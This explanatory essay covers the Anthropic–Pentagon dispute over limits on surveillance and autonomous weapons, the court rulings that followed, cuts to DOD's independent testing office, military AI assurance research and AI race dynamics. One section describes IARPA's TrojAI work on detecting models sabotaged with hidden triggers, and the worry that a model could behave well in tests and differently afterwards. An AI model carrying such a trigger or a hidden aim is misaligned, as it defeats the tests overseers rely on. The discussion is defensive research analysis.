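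In autumn 2025 DOD asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept two. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every DOD contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each limit in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that today's AI is not reliable enough for weapons that choose and attack targets without a person involved, although such weapons might one day be critical for defence. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant,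 and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He also said that Anthropic had offered to work with DOD on research to make the systems more reliable, and that DOD had not accepted.

According to the radio station WFMD, DOD spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in either of the uses Anthropic had ruled out: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The disagreement was therefore largely about who decides which uses are allowed. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues in DOD's favour that if a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of a system that a mission depends on, commanders cannot be certain the system will be available to them.

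Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. He threatened to label the company a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to supply the government. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one implied that the company was dangerous and the other that it was essential. Just over an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military. DOD then formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws.

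The courts split over the government's ban on Anthropic. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. She noted that DOD had kept pursuing a contract with Anthropic just after the ban, which made little sense if it feared sabotage. Lin also said DOD was free to choose another supplier.

On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions" but said the law concerned the company's actions rather than its motives, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to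 an ABC News story in Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

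Under the appeals ruling's reasoning, training a model to refuse dangerous requests, which is one of the main ways of making it safer, could count against a company that sells to the military. In describing the risk, the majority pointed out that Anthropic trains Claude not to perform certain tasks. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the judges thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Lin's order described a weaker form of control, finding that the limits for DOD were purely contractual and that Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see directly how DOD used the model.

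The dispute also shows that DOD can affect an AI company's revenue by more than the value of its contracts. Much of DOD's power came from being able to tell other companies which suppliers to avoid. Anthropic's contract was worth at most $200 million. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the company gave the court evidence that it might lose business worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

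### How other AI companies responded

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns, which suggested that DOD could easily turn to them instead. But that month more than 100 Google employees asked for similar limits on military use of the company's Gemini models, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a god complex* (2026). In March, OpenAI and Google employees acting in their personal capacities filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and four technology trade associations filed another.

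OpenAI has since said that its own DOD contracts contain limits. In July 2026 it published principles that rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If DOD accepted those terms, it agreed to much the same limits that it punished Anthropic for keeping. But such limits can have little effect if DOD alone decides whether a particular use breaks them.

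The threat to safety standards is therefore real but less uniform than the ban on Anthropic suggests. A company considering strict terms now knows that it could lose its military business and some other customers, but also that a competitor says it has kept similar terms. DOD still objects to Anthropic's terms. On November 20 its technology chief, Emil Michael, told CNBC that they rule out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those restrictions would be much broader than the two exceptions Anthropic describes.

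### Cuts to the Pentagon's testing office

DOD has also reduced its capacity to check its own systems. Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to judge independently whether major weapons work under realistic conditions. In December 2024 the office issued a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Five months later Hegseth ordered the office cut from 94 people to about 45, MIT Technology Review reported. He said an internal review had found redundant work and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

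That saving is about twice the $150 million a year that governments spend on their AI safety institutes and Britain's Safeguarded AI programme. Most of the office's work was on ordinary weapons, so the cut did not remove $300 million from AI assurance. The Army, Navy and Air Force also have their own testers. But these testers belong to the services that want the weapons, and Congress set up a separate office because it did not want to rely on them alone.

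The timing of the cut in independent testers makes it more worrying. Software that DOD updates every few weeks needs repeated tests, because a new version can fail where the old one worked. After the cut, DOD requested $54.6 billion for its autonomous warfare group in FY2027. If Congress had provided the money, half as many independent testers would have had far more autonomous systems to check.

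### Competition for researchers

Military programmes and AI safety research can compete for the same people even when their funding comes from different sources. Suppose DOD received the $4.5 billion it requested for software that lets uncrewed systems work together, and spent it evenly over four years. If half went on engineers who cost $400,000 a year each, it would pay for about 1,400 of them, or about nine times the low estimate of 150 full-time safety researchers at the three leading AI companies.

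Few of those engineers would otherwise have worked on alignment, since much of their work is in robotics, radio links and control software. Interpretability and alignment researchers can more easily move to product teams at AI companies, which pay far more than the government can and are probably a much bigger rival for safety researchers than DOD. Better evidence would come from tracking where people go when they leave safety teams and how many take defence jobs.

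Military work could also deter potential recruits. The Google letter and the court brief show that some AI company employees care about how armed forces use their work, but they don't show how many would change jobs over it.

### Defence research on reliable AI

Armed forces have strong reasons to want reliable AI. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen. Enemies also try to make military systems fail, which gives DOD more reason than most buyers to study deliberately misleading inputs. Amodei made the same argument in the dispute, saying that unreliable autonomous weapons would endanger American troops as well as civilians.

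DARPA has funded AI assurance research for years. In 2018 it announced AI Next, a multi-year campaign of more than $2 billion. The total covered reliability and security, but also more capable algorithms and the automation of office work, so it is a poor measure of assurance spending. If a tenth went to assurance, that would be about $200 million over the whole campaign.

Explainable AI, a DARPA programme that began in 2017, studied how to help people understand why a system had reached a decision. Its managers concluded in 2021 that explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong, but that ones that took too much effort to follow could make users perform worse. Another programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, developed defences against inputs designed to fool a model, such as a pattern that makes a camera misidentify an object. It produced free software that researchers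 can use to attack their models and test the defences.

In IARPA's TrojAI project, researchers submitted software to detect hidden sabotage in AI models. A sabotaged model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a small coloured shape in an image, and then gives the answer an attacker wants. NIST tested the software on how well it sorted large sets of models into clean and sabotaged ones, typically with about half of each. The project's cost is not public.

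DOD's policy on autonomous weapons creates demand for safety research. Directive 3000.09, which DOD revised in 2023, allows these weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also calls for realistic testing against an enemy who adapts. Senior officials must review most new types of autonomous weapon twice, before development and before use, though the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The policy depends on people to carry out the tests, so cutting testing staff can weaken it even if the text stays the same.

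### How much carries over to advanced AI

Military assurance research fits the broad sense of AI safety well because it covers reliability, security and evidence about how systems behave. Its value for the narrow sense varies greatly between projects. Much of DARPA's work is public.

TrojAI probably comes closest to alignment research. Alignment researchers worry that a model could behave well in tests and differently afterwards, much like a model with a hidden trigger. But people had planted the triggers in TrojAI's models, so the testers knew the right answer for each one. If a model acquired a hidden aim by accident during training, nobody would have a reliable answer to check the detector against, and a detector that found every planted trigger could still miss that aim.

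Explainable AI overlaps less with interpretability as safety researchers now practise it. The programme mainly studied whether explanations helped users do a task. An explanation can help a user without accurately describing the model's internal computations, but researchers would need an accurate description to detect deception. Work on misleading inputs is useful against attempts to get round a chatbot's safeguards, though it is designed for threats from outside the model.

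The larger difference is in the two fields' assumptions. Assurance engineers test whether a system does what its user needs, and for a target-recognition system they can write down the right answers and count the errors. Researchers working on very advanced AI have to deal with systems whose work people may not be able to check, and with users whose aims may be harmful. An accurate autonomous weapon would pass a good assurance test but still be dangerous if a government used it to attack its own citizens.

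Assurance could also lead to risk compensation. If better testing convinces commanders that a drone rarely attacks the wrong target, they may use it in crowded cities as well as empty deserts. Halving the error rate while using the drone four times as often would double the number of mistakes.

Rejecting a joint reliability project between Anthropic and DOD looks like a missed opportunity. Anthropic had models and researchers, DOD had demanding uses for them, and both said they did not want unreliable autonomous weapons. The research would have counted as safety work, broadly defined, and any methods it produced for finding rare failures might also have helped with more advanced systems.

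### Whether falling behind is itself a danger

Defence officials argue that moving too slowly is also unsafe. In his January 2026 memo on AI strategy, Hegseth described military AI as a race in which "speed wins" (quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*). The memo treats delay as a risk to military readiness and deterrence. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports Michael's view that DOD has long used too little AI and must now adopt it quickly. Amodei partly agrees, writing that the United States and other democracies need AI to defend themselves against autocracies.

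*Racing to the Precipice* gives the argument some support. In its model, when every team knows the others' capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams. With an enmity of 1, the risk of disaster is 80% if the lead is 0.2 and 20% if it is 0.8. A country far ahead can be careful without being overtaken, so disaster is less likely than in a close race.

Critics reply that trying to get ahead can create the danger it is supposed to prevent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race to build AI far more capable than people would leave less time to solve alignment, divert resources from safety research and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate. Officials who see falling behind as unacceptable might tolerate a more than 10% risk of losing control of such AI.

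A large lead can also make the rival more reckless. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* models two states that can use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state holds back unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the trailing state is fairly close, it may cut corners for a chance of winning, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. The second case seems closer to that of the United States and China. If so, more American spending could increase the danger even if American systems were safe.

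An experiment offers modest support for this. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a simple race in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices earned more immediately but raised the chance of a setback for a player who won or tied. The study found no difference in caution between maximum risks of 60% and 90%, although the researchers had expected more at 90%.

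Players reacted more to each other. In comparable positions, an opponent's unsafe move raised the odds of an unsafe reply by 80% to 90%. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but the evidence for this was weaker and depended on how the researchers set up the analysis. The researchers had not planned either test in advance, and a setback in the game affected only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster could also affect others. The results are therefore only weak evidence of how governments might behave.

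The defence argument also conflates two kinds of lead. A lead in the most capable models could give American companies time for alignment research before rivals caught up, but a lead in using drones and targeting software helps to win wars without giving them that time. Hegseth's memo is mainly about adopting commercial AI faster, so its case rests on deterrence and has little bearing on the safety of advanced models.

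Either kind of lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses it to slow down when tests go badly. DOD could restore the staff who run independent tests and delay autonomous weapons that fail them. Hegseth's memo instead tells commanders to manage "cycle time and adoption rates as decisive variables", which rewards them for moving quickly rather than for slowing down after bad results.
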